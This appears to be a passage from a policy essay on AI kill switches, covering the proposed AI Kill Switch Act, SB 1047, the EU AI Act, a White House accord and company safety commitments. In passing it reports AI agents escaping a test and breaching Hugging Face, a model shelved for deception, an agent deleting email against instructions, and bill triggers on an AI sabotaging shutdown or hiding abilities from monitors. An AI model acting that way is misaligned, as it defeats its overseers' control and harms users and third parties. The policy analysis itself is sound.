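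Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could need a new permission message each minute to keep running. The design would be fail-safe because a model that cut the connection would stop its own chips. But fail-safe designs can cause trouble, as Fukushima's condenser did when its valves closed during the power cut. If, to use invented numbers, one message in a million went missing, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose a chip about every ten minutes, and a large training run can stall when one chip stops. Designers could let a chip miss several messages before it stops, but that would also give a rogue model longer to run.

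Shutting down a model does more harm as the model becomes more useful. A bank or hospital that has built its software around one model needs a backup, or whoever can shut the model down will hesitate to do it. TechTarget reports that some businesses already ask their AI suppliers for contracts that include controls for stopping a system themselves.

Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". Knight Capital's technicians had no such policies in 2012.

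### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. A company would have to comply if it offered such a system to others and had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

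The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules for these companies. The companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the whole system down. The department would also have to consider requiring gentler steps, such as throttling a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving essential services to an earlier version.

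A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". The bill counts four kinds:

- The system, or someone else, sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its makers did not intend that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

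After determining that such an incident had occurred, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

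Companies could be fined $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other violations. A company that only just qualified for the law would have revenue of about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would be more than ten times its revenue. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so the same fine would take about 15 percent of its revenue. The government could also ask a court to enforce the law, which might worry a large company more than the fine.

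The bill deals well with who decides to shut a system down, because a company that hesitated to stop its own product would have to obey an outside order and face a penalty that grew with each day of delay. It does less to ensure that the shutdown would work. Companies would have to maintain the ability to shut a system down, but they would not have to practise. Inspectors would check compliance with an order only after the company reported that it had complied. A company would also escape a fine for a technical defect if it fixed the defect within 30 days of discovering it, even if it first learned during an emergency that its switch was broken. The department could close this gap by requiring drills in its rules, as the stock exchanges did with their circuit breakers.

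The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress doesn't, he can reintroduce it with more influence, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will control the chamber from January.

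The bill also competes with the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, which would set federal rules for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The version they introduced would have stopped states from adding their own duties in these areas. Lieu objects to federal rules that limit how strict states can be, and in November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would let states keep stronger laws.

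### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face breach, and reporters linked the two. But the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack. The breach drew attention to the bill but is very unlikely to have influenced its wording.

This may explain why the bill applies so poorly to the breach. A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test. Most of them also ran on an unreleased model, which would not meet the bill's criteria for who is covered. The rest ran on a model that OpenAI sold, but they were taking the same test.

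A government lawyer might argue that the attack was no longer part of a test once the agents had left OpenAI's systems. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and nobody controlled the environment by then. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the bill also exempts "other structured testing", a term it does not define. A company could argue this for weeks, but it would have to obey any order while it appealed.

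Some exemption is reasonable because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a company that had to report every case might test less. But the bill could exempt only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. That would have required reporting the breach without discouraging ordinary tests.

The revenue test has a similar weakness. If regulators applied it to each model separately, a model released this year would have earned nothing last year, and almost every new model would be exempt. If they applied it to a product such as ChatGPT, the law would clearly cover OpenAI. The department must update the definitions every year and could use an update to settle which reading applies. Even then, a company that kept its most capable model for its own research might fall outside the law.

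Even without the exemptions, the 15-day reporting deadline would have been a problem, because it suits investigations better than emergencies. Staff noticed some agents using the internet without permission in late May, and counting from then, a report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack. But if OpenAI had first recognised an incident when the alarm went off on 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents got into Hugging Face.

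### Fear of the people with the switch

Some critics fear the government more than AI. Charles (2026) warned in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that the bill would let officials shut down AI technology "on a whim". Klaassen and Frazier (2026) raised a more careful objection in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers had left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

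The bill addresses some of these concerns. It names the official and requires consultation with the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, and the secretary must report each order to Congress. But its definition of a loss-of-control scenario is broad. Read literally, it could include an agent that deleted a user's email against instructions, as Summer Yue's did, if the agent ran on a large enough model. An official who wanted to punish a company could soon find such an incident to justify an order, and the company would have to appeal first to that same official.

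The US government has already forced two AI models offline without a law requiring a kill switch. In June 2026, it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Commerce Department then imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

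The episode shows that a company can withdraw a major model when the government insists. It also supports the critics, since an order about some users ended access to the models for all of them. But blocking the bill would not remove that danger, because officials could still use export controls. A law with defined triggers and a way to challenge orders in court could restrain them better, particularly if each order expired after a few days unless a judge extended it.

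### California, Europe and Britain

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down before they started training it, but the bill did not become law. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It would have applied whether or not the developer had released the model or made money from it, so it would probably have covered OpenAI's experimental model if that model was large enough. The shutdown requirement excluded copies beyond the developer's control.

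OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom argued that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. Small models can be dangerous too, but the state could add rules for them and still require developers to be able to shut down the largest ones. In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents but does not require them to be able to shut down their models.

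The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires that people overseeing a "high-risk" system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit and helping to run power grids. The requirement depends on what a system is used for rather than how powerful its model is, so a general coding agent would not usually need a stop button. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a product reaches the market, a gap much like the one in Lieu's bill.

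The stop requirement was supposed to apply from August 2026, but the EU has delayed it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies until as late as December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Companies had complained, fairly, that the technical standards they needed were not ready. But the delay means that a safeguard most Europeans would probably consider basic will take effect years after the law requiring it was passed.

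In Britain, the government refused a House of Lords proposal on shutting AI down.

### The White House Accord

The American government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, two weeks after the Politico poll, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards.

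The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signers left open the possibility of making it law later, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

The government has since added deadlines. On 3 December Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The accord's usefulness will depend largely on those standards. They will fill a gap in Lieu's bill if they require companies to show an auditor that they can find and stop every copy of a model. Requiring only a written procedure would not be enough, since Knight Capital could have met that standard.

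Companies can police themselves well, as American nuclear operators have done through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but INPO has an insurer and a regulator behind it. An AI company that broke the accord would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. AI companies would also pay their own auditors, who may be lenient to keep the work.

### Promises that depend on rivals

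Vermeer doubts that companies would use a kill switch even if they had one. He told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned" because shutting down a system interrupts the company's business and helps its competitors. The companies' own safety policies allow for these incentives.

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to the Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The exception allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

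This is reasonable for some dangers. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI protects few people by refusing to help them. But the argument does not work for a model that escapes its developer's control, because a rogue agent from OpenAI would add to the harm done by another company's. Exceptions can also spread, since one careless company could give OpenAI grounds to weaken its safeguards, which could then give a third company grounds to do the same.

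Anthropic had made a stronger promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training whenever its models became too powerful for the safety measures it had ready. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker commitment. According to Time magazine, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on risk.

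Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be true, and a company that falls far behind loses its influence over how others build AI. But the new condition applies only to a company that thinks it is in the lead. In a close race, each company can honestly believe it is slightly behind, so none has to stop. The earlier promise would also have mattered most under competitive pressure, but Anthropic withdrew it as that pressure grew.

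### A joint slowdown and a lawsuit

Companies that are afraid to slow down alone could try to do it together. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested making kill switches mandatory.

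Within a week, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They claimed that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Antitrust law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less, because customers then pay more for worse products. A joint slowdown would limit what the companies produce, whatever their reasons.

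The suit may well fail, since people who publicly express the same opinion have not necessarily agreed to act on it. But it could still give company lawyers a reason to discourage useful talks about safety. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for such talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because an exemption for slowing down could also protect companies that wanted to keep prices high or shut out new competitors.

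A slowdown also needs a threshold that every company can measure. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

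Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards other kinds of training. Stock exchanges can base a circuit breaker on a public index, but AI companies do not yet have a comparable measure. A government could impose a common limit even if rivals did not agree to one, but it would need such a measure to enforce the limit. President Trump has also opposed a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage.

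### The model OpenAI held back

Companies sometimes hold back a product at their own expense. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

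This counts against Vermeer's pessimism. No law required OpenAI to hold the model back, and its rivals were still selling theirs. The tests found a problem the public could not have seen, and OpenAI acted on it before any customer was hurt. The company has also said its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

OpenAI had selfish reasons too. Two months after its agents had broken into another company, a second scandal involving a deceptive model could have brought lawsuits and tougher laws. Public fear probably gave OpenAI more reason to be cautious by making the consequences of a failure worse. If so, the case supports the claim that fear produces safeguards, but OpenAI might have decided differently if the public had been less afraid.

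Declining to release a model is also easier than stopping one that people already use, because no customer loses a service and staff can keep working on the model. But the model still runs inside the company, where the July breach began. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was short. Holding back a model for a year while a rival sold a better one would be a much harder test.
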